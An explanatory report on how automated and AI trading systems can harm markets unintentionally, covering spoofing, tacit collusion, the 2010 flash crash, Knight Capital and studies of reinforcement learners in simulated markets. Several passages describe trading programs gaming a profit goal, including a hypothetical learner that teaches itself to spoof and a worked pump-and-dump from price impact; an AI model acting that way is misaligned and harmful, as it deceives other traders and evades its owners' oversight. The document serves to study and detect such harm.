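# Detecting Unintended Market Harm in Opaque AI Trading Systems

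## How trading systems can harm a market without anyone intending it

Automated trading is the buying and selling of financial assets by computer programs. The programs decide what to trade, send orders to an exchange and cancel them, while a person supervises without approving each step. Many firms now leave most of their trading decisions to such programs. Some programs follow rules that a programmer wrote, while others use machine learning to work out what to do from past data or their own trial and error.

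A trading program can damage a market even if its owner wants only an honest profit. It may push a price far from any sensible value, mislead other traders about supply and demand, or reach prices with rival programs that cost everybody else money. The owner may never find out, because trading firms usually spot trouble when they lose money, and a program that misleads other traders may well be profitable.

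### The order book

On most exchanges traders meet through an order book, the list of all waiting offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $10.05 | | 1,000 |
| $10.03 | | 500 |
| $10.02 | | 300 |
| $10.00 | 400 | |
| $9.99 | 600 | |
| $9.97 | 900 | |

The highest price any buyer will pay is $10.00 and the lowest any seller will accept is $10.02, so nothing trades yet. Traders call the two-cent gap the spread and often treat its midpoint, $10.01, as the current price.

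Now a fund sends an order to buy 1,000 shares at once. The fund buys the 300 shares at $10.02, the 500 at $10.03 and 200 of those at $10.05, and pays $10,031 in total. The cheapest remaining offer is now $10.05, so the midpoint has risen to $10.025. There was no news about the company, and this rise, caused by the order itself, is called the order's price impact.

A market is liquid when large orders have little price impact. Liquidity comes from other traders' waiting offers rather than from the asset itself, and those traders can withdraw their offers at any moment. Many of the offers belong to market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day and earn the spread. If the sellers in the example had withdrawn half of every offer a moment earlier, the fund would have bought all 900 remaining shares and still been 100 short.

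### The harms

Spoofing works because traders use the order book to judge supply and demand as well as to trade. A spoofer misleads them by placing orders it intends to cancel. In the example, a trader with 400 shares to sell could first enter an order to buy 5,000 at $9.99. Others see heavy demand and raise their own bids to $10.01. The trader sells to them and cancels the 5,000-share order, gaining a cent a share, or $4, which is worthwhile only for a program that can repeat this all day.

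In a pump-and-dump, a trader makes real purchases large enough to push the price up, waits for others to assume the rise reflects news, and sells to them at the higher price. In self-trading, the same owner is both buyer and seller. Ownership doesn't change, but the public record shows a price and volume that others may mistake for genuine interest. Two programs at the same firm can do this by accident if neither checks whose order it is trading against.

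Tacit collusion means that rivals hold back from competing without any agreement or communication. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator, describes one way trading programs could begin to collude like this. Each program would learn that aggressive price cuts only provoke matching cuts, and so stop making them. Market makers whose programs did this would charge every other trader a wider spread.

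Herding is when many traders buy or sell together more often than they would by chance. A shared source of information can cause it. In April 2025 an account on X with about 1,100 followers falsely posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 index of American shares swung from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, adding and then losing trillions of dollars in value. The AFM treats the episode as a warning about trading models that take in the same feeds. But people trade on rumours too, and the AFM does not separate their effect on the swing from that of the models.

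Runaway orders are the simplest of these harms. A software fault or a wrong setting makes a program keep sending unwanted orders until somebody stops it.

Trading can cost other traders money without harming the market. The AFM also worries about programs that learn to recognise a pension fund's large purchase from its traces in the order book and buy ahead of it. The fund pays more, but the program has used no inside information, and whether this is harm or just sharp competition is a matter of judgement.

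### What kinds of system trade

The oldest trading programs follow fixed rules, such as "sell 1% of the order every five minutes". When one goes badly wrong, an engineer can read its rules and explain why.

A predictive model estimates something, such as the next minute's price, from patterns in past data. Other code then decides what to do with the estimate. The FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026) gives the example of a program that spreads a large order over time so as to match the market's average price. Machine learning forecasts prices and volumes, and ordinary rules split the order and send it. (The FMSB, or Financial Markets Standards Board, is an industry body that issues standards of conduct for wholesale markets.)

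Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, such as profit. The program places orders, records what they earned, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The engineer chooses the goal but does not write the strategy, which the program learns in training. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl point out in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that such programs can take account of trading costs, liquidity and their own price impact. In principle, a program that can learn to avoid its price impact can also learn to exploit it.

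An LLM agent is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In trading, it reads information, decides what to do, and places orders through software tools. Language models are slow by trading standards. In the FMSB's example of a currency dealer, the model only turns news and analysts' reports into a signal, several steps away from any order.

Real systems mix these parts, so "AI trading" can mean anything from a forecasting module inside an old program to an agent with a free hand. For the second sort of case the FMSB worked through an imagined example. Two dealers, independently of each other, set reinforcement learners to quote prices for the bonds of medium-sized companies. Three things could go wrong:

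- Both learners react to the same event and withdraw their offers together, and the price lurches.
- One learner takes a price movement for a market signal when its own trades caused it, trades faster in response, and pushes the price further.
- One learner discovers that placing large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancelling them improves its own trades. It has taught itself to spoof.

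This is a thought experiment by practitioners, not a record of real events. It is useful because nobody in it deliberately breaks a rule or writes faulty code. The AFM calls the underlying problem specification gaming, in which a program satisfies its stated goal in a way its designers did not want. The goal "maximise profit" leaves out much that a human trader would take for granted.

### Why managers may not see it

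One obstacle is that people cannot explain an opaque model's decisions by reading its code or rules. Azzutti and his co-authors say this can happen because a firm keeps its methods secret, its staff lack the expertise, or the learning method produces a model too complicated to follow. The AFM adds that a learning model's behaviour can change with data and markets even while its code stays the same. A supervisor who asks why the program placed an order at a particular moment may get no usable answer.

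The FMSB puts less emphasis on explaining models and more on monitoring their outputs. A firm can compare a price forecast with the actual price even if nobody understands the forecast. It can also check the model's orders, before they reach the market, against hard limits on their size, their price and the position the firm may build up. These measures are sensible protection against blunders but much weaker protection against manipulation, because every order in a spoof can be within the size and price limits, and the profit looks like good performance. The FMSB therefore also wants its bond dealers to have separate controls that search for forbidden patterns of conduct.

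Speed is a separate obstacle that would remain even if every model were perfectly legible, because a person can switch off a program only after an alarm has sounded and someone has understood it. When the US derivatives regulator proposed guidance on disruptive trading, the exchange operator CME objected that liquidity could come and go within milliseconds and that traders could not practically assess market conditions before each order, as recorded in the final guidance (CFTC, 2013).

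Harm is hardest to see when it depends on how other traders react. In the earlier example of the two bond dealers, each firm's learning system cuts its offers when prices swing sharply. Each firm's records show a prudent decision, but the market is harmed because both systems cut their offers at once. The AFM writes of outcomes that "no single participant can foresee or control". Even a manager who could read every number in the firm's own model would not find out from it how the other firm's system will react.

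### Who watches, and with what data

The trading firm knows most about its own system. It has the code, training history, inputs, every order and the resulting profit. It usually sees other traders' activity only as anonymous entries in the order book.

The exchange sees every order and cancellation on its own market and knows which member firm sent each one, so it is well placed to catch spoofing, and it can halt trading. It does not see the model behind the orders, or what the same firm is doing on another exchange, which Azzutti and colleagues regard as the chief weakness of present oversight. They say oversight is also weakened because exchanges compete for the business of the traders they police, and because some traders reach the market through another firm's connection and can find ways around the access rules.

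Regulators have the widest view of the market because they can combine records from many firms and exchanges. In most large jurisdictions, firms must declare their algorithmic trading, label the orders it generates and keep records. But the rules focus on behaviour in the market and leave most testing to the firms. According to Azzutti and colleagues, regulators therefore know little about how the systems work inside.

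### What "unintended" means in law

In ordinary speech, harm is unintended if nobody wanted it. Lawyers make finer distinctions, and American and European law differ on where intended harm ends and unintended harm begins.

American law on futures and other derivatives defines spoofing by the trader's intent. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* section describes it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the section, does not apply it to accidents or negligence, but does not require an intent to manipulate anybody either. In July 2013 the commission imposed its first penalty under the ban, requiring Panther Energy Trading and its principal, Michael Coscia, to pay $2.8 million in fines and surrendered profits. Mondaq's *CFTC Update Commodity Futures Trading Commission Assesses Penalty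 in First Spoofing Case* notes that the commission's guidance required only "some degree of intent" to cancel.

The same section sets different standards of intent for other conduct. Disrupting trade in the closing period, when the day's settlement price forms, is illegal only if the trader was at least reckless, meaning the carelessness was so extreme that the trader can hardly have been unaware of it. The ban on trading at a worse price than the best one available mentions no state of mind, though the CFTC said it would not pursue a single, purely accidental violation.

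The spoofing clause is hard to apply to a self-taught program. An engineer who writes code to place orders and cancel them before anyone can accept has the required intent. But if a program finds the same pattern by trial and error and nobody at the firm knows, it is unclear whose intent a prosecutor would prove.

Article 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) defines market manipulation partly by its effects. It includes an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, unless the trader establishes both a legitimate reason and conformity with an accepted market practice. The article names algorithmic and high-frequency strategies and covers cancelled orders. Some other clauses depend on what the person knew. For example, spreading false information counts only if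 the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. The regulation remains in force, with amendments. Under the quoted clause, the bond dealer's self-taught spoofing could be manipulation even if no one at the firm knew about it.

*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) argues that learning systems strain the law. Rules against market abuse rest on intent and causation, but a learning system may arrive at manipulation because it is profitable, without anyone instructing it to. If the model is opaque, investigators cannot show why it acted. If many people chose the data, set the reward, tested the program and ran it, investigators must also work out what each of them contributed. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Azzutti and Stiehl (2021) wrote that such rules "can arguably cease to function" when applied to autonomous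 black boxes.

The gap is narrower than that sounds. Their later paper distinguishes four ways in which AI trading can go wrong: somebody deceives or hacks the program, bad design or control causes an accident, a person builds the program to cheat, or the program teaches itself to cheat. Only the last involves a manipulative strategy with no human manipulator, and the paper calls it an unsettled question how much human guidance a program would need to learn one. The European clause also meets part of the objection because it can apply without intent, but a criminal conviction in the most advanced jurisdictions still requires proof of a guilty state of mind. *AI-driven Market Manipulation and Limits of the EU law enforcement regime* (Azzutti, 2022) proposed a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation, which would move the law further away from requiring intent.

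Regulators and industry reply that firms are still responsible for their systems. The AFM holds market participants "fully accountable" however complicated the technology is. The FMSB wants every trading agent to have two named owners, one for the code and one for the business use. It also says that collusion between AI agents is in principle no different from collusion between human traders.

This is the right answer to who should bear the responsibility, but it does not supply the intent that American spoofing law requires. It also does not reveal the harm, since a firm can be accountable for years for conduct that nobody has noticed. Detection matters to the legal question too, because a manager who sees the cancelled orders in an alert and leaves the program running will find it much harder to claim it was an accident.

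### How far AI trading has gone in 2026

Trading systems that teach themselves to spoof are not yet common in live markets. Practitioners told the FMSB for its February 2026 review that firms mostly use AI in small modules of larger systems, to estimate liquidity, recommend trading venues or forecast prices. People supervise those systems and can intervene, and the review found no fully autonomous systems and no known use of generative AI to trade directly. These accounts are first-hand, but they come from the FMSB's own members, who have an interest in showing that existing controls are enough.

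The AFM came to much the same view in April, saying that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread". It had found in 2023, however, that machine learning was widespread in algorithmic trading.

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a similar assessment of the wider financial system in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She told a parliamentary committee on 1 April that firms had not adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. She expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", because firms intend to use more of it.

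The Bank of England's warnings grew stronger over the year. By June, Breeden was warning that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and might need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned of collusion and the loss of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Eight days later, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that human traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships.

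The FMSB acknowledges that ordinary trading technology, without AI, has already caused flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes.

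## Two accidents with simple algorithms: the flash crash of 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012

Trading programs damaged markets well before any of them could learn. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the Knight Capital accident of 1 August 2012 both happened in live American markets, and the programs at the centre of both followed fixed rules that an engineer could read. Regulators later reconstructed both events in detail, so we can see who could have noticed the trouble and when.

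### The flash crash

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, worries about Greek government debt had unsettled American markets. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, and it trades only on the Chicago exchange CME. The company owned shares and wanted to protect itself against a fall in their prices, which would earn it a gain on the futures it had sold.

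The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, investigated the crash together and released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) printed an edited summary. The staffs did not name the seller, but news outlets widely took it to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

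The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had sold at least as many contracts in a single day once in the previous year. That time, it combined manual trading with algorithms that accounted for price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

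Traders often tie a large order to volume because a busy market can usually absorb more selling. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 9% of that, or 900. Fast-trading firms buy the 900 but don't want to keep them, so they resell them to one another. If each contract changes hands five times before someone buys it to keep, the 900 contracts add 4,500 to the minute's volume. The program then sells 9% of 14,500, or 1,305.

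| Minute | Program's sales if each contract changes hands 5 times | Program's sales if each contract changes hands 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 4,056 |

In this simplified market, the program's sales each minute equal 0.09 × (10,000 + *k* × its sales in the previous minute), where *k* is the number of times each contract changes hands. If *k* is 11 or less, sales level off. If it is 12 or more, they grow every minute without limit. The real market was much messier, but the arithmetic shows how a rule that works well in calm trading can sell faster and faster once its buyers start reselling.

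The early buyers that day included high-frequency traders, firms that trade very often by computer and hold positions only briefly. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold some 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, adding to the selling pressure from the program. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, almost half of all volume, but their net holdings rose by only about 200. The value of waiting buy orders had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to about $58 million. The E-mini fell 1.7% in 15 seconds, and more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

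At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes while prices were rising.

The trouble in individual shares was just beginning. Many firms had set their systems to pause automatically if prices moved too far, and those pauses now took effect at about the same time. Staff had to judge whether the prices were real, how much they could lose, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some firms returned with worse offers, and a significant number withdrew completely. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", absurdly low bids that market makers post to meet a duty to quote when they don't want to trade. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives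 the example of Accenture, a consulting firm whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

As in the example of the two bond dealers, it was sensible for each firm to withdraw, but the regulators' staff concluded in their joint report that many firms withdrawing at once could produce a liquidity crisis. The SEC and the exchanges responded with a rule that paused all trading in a share for five minutes after its price moved 10%, so that firms no longer had to decide separately whether to withdraw.

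### How much the program was to blame

The regulators' staff blamed both the program and the nervous market it sold into, where more than half of the waiting E-mini bids had disappeared before it sold a single contract. Bloomberg later reported that, within four days of the crash, CME had said it found no sign that algorithmic trading in its index futures caused the movements, and had pointed to the stock exchanges instead. CME was defending its own market. Waddell & Reed said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract and had not meant to disrupt anything. Varma, in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, found few convincing explanations in the joint report.

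The program was a large seller, but others sold heavily too. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were trading to change their holdings, rather than to buy and sell within minutes, sold more than 80,000 contracts net. The program sold about 35,000 of these.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, with the account on each side. They found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days, while slower market makers changed their pattern. All the middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell, so a price fall was the only way to attract enough other buyers. The study fits the official account well but is not independent support for it, because an early version supplied part of the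 joint report's analysis and Kirilenko co-wrote both.

Analysts also disagreed about how the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately against waiting bids. If so, the program had waited for buyers and could hardly have driven the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues countered by citing Menkveld and Yueshen, who had obtained the seller's own trading data and found that half of the orders waited for buyers and half were market orders, which take whatever price is available.

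*The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) puts more weight on the links between markets. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than a fund holding the same shares, traders called arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell the fund, which brings buyers from the stock market to the futures market. The paper reports "suggestive evidence" that this link failed, leaving the seller to rely on buyers in a single venue. An account of the work in INSEAD Knowledge adds that prices fell out of line across venues just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash.

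The program is best described as the trigger in a market that had become fragile for other reasons. Trading after 2:45 supports this, because the program sold faster than before but the price rose once other buyers had returned.

### Five years to find a spoofer

In April 2015 the CFTC charged another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with spoofing and manipulation over more than five years (CFTC, 2015). According to its complaint, he had adapted an off-the-shelf trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices, at least three or four price levels above the lowest offer in the book. Other traders could see these orders but were unlikely to trade with them. When the market moved, the program moved the orders to keep their distance, and it eventually cancelled nearly all of them.

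Sarao ran the program for over two hours before the plunge on 6 May. The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, describes five sell orders of 600 contracts each, and later a sixth order, which were replaced or modified more than 19,000 times. The orders were worth about $200 million, a twentieth of the mutual fund's order, but according to Bloomberg they made up between 20% and 29% of all the sell orders then waiting.

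It is doubtful that Sarao's orders contributed to the crash. Aldrich and his co-authors had millisecond data on the E-mini order book, covering ten price levels on each side. They found the build-up of sell orders far from the current price that Sarao's conduct would produce. But when they tested a variety of days, such distant imbalances did little or nothing to predict price movements. They judged it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash, and found the mutual fund's sale consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some firms' programs were monitoring the distant orders and left the market because of them.

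Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*). A court also ordered him to pay about $38.6 million in penalties and surrendered profits (CFTC, *Release Number 7486-16*, 2016). The settlement covered successful manipulation of the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010 (*CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*). The settlement is good evidence of what he did that day, but much weaker evidence of why the market crashed.

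British police arrested Sarao on 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash. A whistleblower who had studied the crash brought the case to regulators, the whistleblower's lawyer told Bloomberg. A getAbstract summary of Liam Vaughan's book about Sarao describes a trader in Chicago who was testing a new system on data from the day of the crash when he noticed large blocks of sell orders that moved with the market and never traded.

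The official investigation had missed the orders because they were cancelled. Kirilenko told Bloomberg that the two agencies had based their study of these futures mainly on completed trades, which don't include cancelled orders. CME, the exchange, did have records of the orders. It had noticed Sarao placing and cancelling large numbers of them in 2009 and warned him, and it was in touch with him about his trading even on the day of the crash. He carried on for years.

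### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its accident is easier to explain than the flash crash because almost everything happened inside one firm. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

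Knight's order router, SMARS, split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had once done this, using a counter to stop when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone had switched Power Peg on after that, it would have kept sending orders without stopping.

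In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

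When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

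Knight's trades also affected other traders, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some better. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers as well.

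The firm had received a warning in the hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the function that would soon cause the firm's losses. Separate orders for early trading triggered the emails, but the cause was the same botched installation. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

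Knight had already had an accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

### Checks that would have caught it

The most direct check compares the orders a router sends with the orders it received. If a customer asks for 500 shares, the completed trades and the child orders still waiting should never add up to more than 500. The SEC named this as a control that SMARS lacked. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but nothing passed this on to the router. The comparison doesn't require judging what a normal price or a normal day looks like, and it would have revealed the excess orders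 almost immediately on 1 August.

An order-rate limit caps the number of orders a program can send in a given time. Knight was making about 1,500 unwanted trades a second on average. The cap is hard to choose because a router that handles 1% of American share trading is always busy. A limit for each stock or each parent order would have been more likely to catch the repeated orders than a limit on the whole router.

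A position limit caps what the firm may own or owe. The account where the unwanted shares began to collect had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control connected that limit to the sending of orders. Knight's positions reached about $6.65 billion. Had they grown at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen at the opening, but the screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones had come from.

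A kill switch cancels a program's waiting orders and blocks new ones. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, based on their profits and losses, but no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without such guidance, engineers who think they are about to find the fault have a reason to delay disconnecting it.

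Knight's router had a reasonable control that stopped orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market, but it missed the runaway orders. Those came from customer orders that had arrived before the opening, which the control did not cover. Even where it did apply, it would not have stopped a flood of orders at ordinary prices.

The checks suited to Knight's failure might not have stopped the mutual fund's program in 2010. The program sent the orders its owner had asked for and stopped at the right total. The fault was in the instruction, so comparing the orders with it would have revealed no error. A minimum price or a maximum number of contracts per minute would have helped, but someone would have had to think of adding it beforehand.

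### The market access rule

The SEC charged Knight with violating Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. The commission adopted it in November 2010, and firms had to start complying in July 2011, about a year before the accident. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or with their own money.

As the SEC applied it to Knight, the rule requires several things:

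- Controls that block orders once a customer or the firm itself would exceed a preset credit or capital limit.
- Controls that block erroneous orders, including orders of the wrong price or size and apparent duplicates.
- Written descriptions of the controls and procedures, which the firm must keep.
- A review of how well the controls work, at least once a year, and a yearly certificate from the chief executive that they comply.

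The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, and lets the firm set the numerical limits. Knight fell short on every item in the list. Its chief executive had signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" for complying. Its compliance staff had reviewed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

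Unlike the American ban on spoofing, this rule does not depend on the firm's intentions. Knight violated it by lacking the required controls, and by the SEC's reckoning the violation had started more than a year before anything went wrong. The violation was legally "willful", but that meant only that Knight knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. A rule like this can cover a self-taught program without anyone having to decide whose intent counts, but it covers only the harms that somebody can write a control for.

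Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the $460 million Knight had already lost in the accident.

### Citigroup, where the alarms worked

Knight's emails contained warnings, but nobody had designed them as alarms. At Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022, a trader received alarms and dismissed them. He meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but entered the figure in the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

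A pop-up window had shown the trader 711 warning messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and he was able to override them all without scrolling down. In May 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. They criticised it for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, and for monitoring too slowly while the algorithm was selling. People who see many warnings every day learn to click past them. For an order thousands of times too large, a block is better than a warning, because no trader could have a good reason to go ahead with the order.

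### Readable programs, unseen harm

All of these programs could be understood by reading them, but that helps only when someone thinks to look and knows what conditions the program will meet. Anyone who read Power Peg's code could have found that the counter was missing, but nobody at Knight had a reason to read it because the firm had stopped using it nine years before. The mutual fund's selling rule can be stated in one sentence, yet its owner did not foresee what it would do in a thin market.

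The flash crash was also opaque for a reason unrelated to machine learning. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts can't see the specifications of the other trading programs active that day, so nobody can rerun the event to test a theory of it. This is partly why its causes are disputed.

Locating the fault would be harder in a learning system. Knight's fault was old code on one server, and investigators could trace its history back to 2003. A fault in a trained model may have no such definite location. The firm would then have to detect the problem from outside the model, using orders, positions and prices, which would have been enough at Knight.

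## Reinforcement learners that discover manipulation, and how order data gives it away

The trading programs in 2010 and 2012 followed instructions that people had written, whereas a reinforcement learner works out its own strategy. Several researchers have studied whether a learner whose only goal is profit will end up manipulating the market. Their learners all traded in simulated markets, though some simulations replayed real orders or used measurements from real exchanges.

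### A profit from price impact alone

The simplest case needs one trader and a rule for how trades move the price. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, write the market price after each trade as

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *f*(*v*ₜ) + *σξ*ₜ

Here *v*ₜ is the amount traded at step *t*, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The function *f* gives the trade's lasting effect on the price. The last term is random movement, where *ξ* is a draw from the standard normal distribution and *σ*, the volatility, sets the size of the swings. The trader deals at a slightly worse price than the market's:

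*S*ₜ₋₁ + *κv*ₜ

A larger purchase therefore costs more per unit and a larger sale brings in less, but this second effect disappears after the trade.

The lasting effect is *f*(*v*) = *θ* × sign(*v*) × |*v*|ᵟ, with the exponent *δ* between 0 and 1. This function is concave, so doubling a trade less than doubles its effect on the price. Studies of real markets often find this shape in the immediate effect of single trades. In the model, the lasting effect has the same shape, which is a stronger assumption.

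A dynamic arbitrage is a series of trades in which the amounts bought and sold are equal but the expected cash profit is positive. All of that profit comes from how the trader's own trades moved the price.

Suppose the lasting effect is the square root of the trade's size, *κ* is 1, and the price starts at $10 with no random movement. A trader buys 0.04 units four times and then sells all 0.16 at once. (A unit could be a million shares.)

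| Trade | Market price before | Price paid or received | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 0.04 | $10.00 | $10.04 | −$0.4016 |
| Buy 0.04 | $10.20 | $10.24 | −$0.4096 |
| Buy 0.04 | $10.40 | $10.44 | −$0.4176 |
| Buy 0.04 | $10.60 | $10.64 | −$0.4256 |
| Sell 0.16 | $10.80 | $10.64 | +$1.7024 |

The profit is $0.048. Each small purchase raises the price by $0.20, for a total of $0.80, while the single large sale lowers it by only $0.40. The price ends $0.40 above where it started, although the trader no longer owns anything.

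With linear impact, each purchase of 0.04 lifts the price by only 0.04. The trader pays $10.10 on average, sells at $10.00 and loses $0.016. No other schedule would be profitable either, because the expected profit of any round trip under linear impact equals (*θ*/2 − *κ*) times the sum of the squared trades, which is negative whenever *κ* is more than half of *θ*.

### Whether a learner can find it

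Tsaknaki and colleagues gave a learner 21 steps in a market like this and required it to finish with no holdings. They set *δ* to 0.1, so that a trade ten times as large moves the price only 26% further. The learner had two neural networks, an "actor" and a "critic". At each step, the actor set the size of the trade based on the current holding, the step number and the price. The critic estimated the future reward from that trade, and training shifted the actor towards trades with higher estimates. Neither network was given the impact formula. Training lasted 500 episodes of 21 steps each.

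A second method had the advantage of starting with the correct form of the price equation. It estimated the equation's three impact parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders that bought at an even pace, then calculated the best schedule as if the estimates were exact. The study tested every strategy on 1,000 new runs. The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths of a currency unit.

| Volatility | Learner, 500 episodes | Fitted model, 500 orders | Fitted model, 5,000 orders | Optimiser with the true formula |
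|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| Intermediate (0.0030) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| Low (0.0020) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

Only the high volatility figure is based on a real share, Microsoft in April 2018. At that level, the fitted models lost money, and the profits of the learner and even of the optimiser with the true formula were too small to distinguish from luck. At intermediate volatility, the learner made a small but statistically significant profit, while the fitted model needed ten times as much data just to break even. At low volatility, the fitted model with 5,000 orders earned more than twice as much as the learner.

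The learner succeeded at intermediate volatility by trading cautiously. The optimiser with the true formula earned five times as much on average, but its results varied so widely from run to run that they failed the same statistical test.

It is also doubtful that the learner discovered much. The rules of the simulation forced the final sale, and the reward formula as printed favours buying at each step. After training, the learner bought for 20 steps and the forced sale completed the manipulation. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed a sign in the reward, the learner sold first and bought everything back at the end. Both directions are equally profitable in this model. The learner itself found suitable amounts to trade, but it did not invent the pump-and-dump.

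### A learner that taught itself to spoof

Spoofing works by misleading other traders, so a simulation built only on a price equation cannot produce it. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) used a simulated exchange with a full order book and about a thousand traders. Most traded on private estimates of what the share was worth. Ten fast traders instead predicted the next price movement from the balance between waiting buy and sell orders, which made them the likely victims of a spoofer.

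Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand. It bought shares, placed bids just under the best bid, and waited for others to raise the price. It kept moving its bids so that nobody could fill them, then sold its shares and cancelled the bids. Byrd used its actions to train a recogniser, a neural network that takes 20 consecutive actions by one trader and returns a score between 0 and 1.

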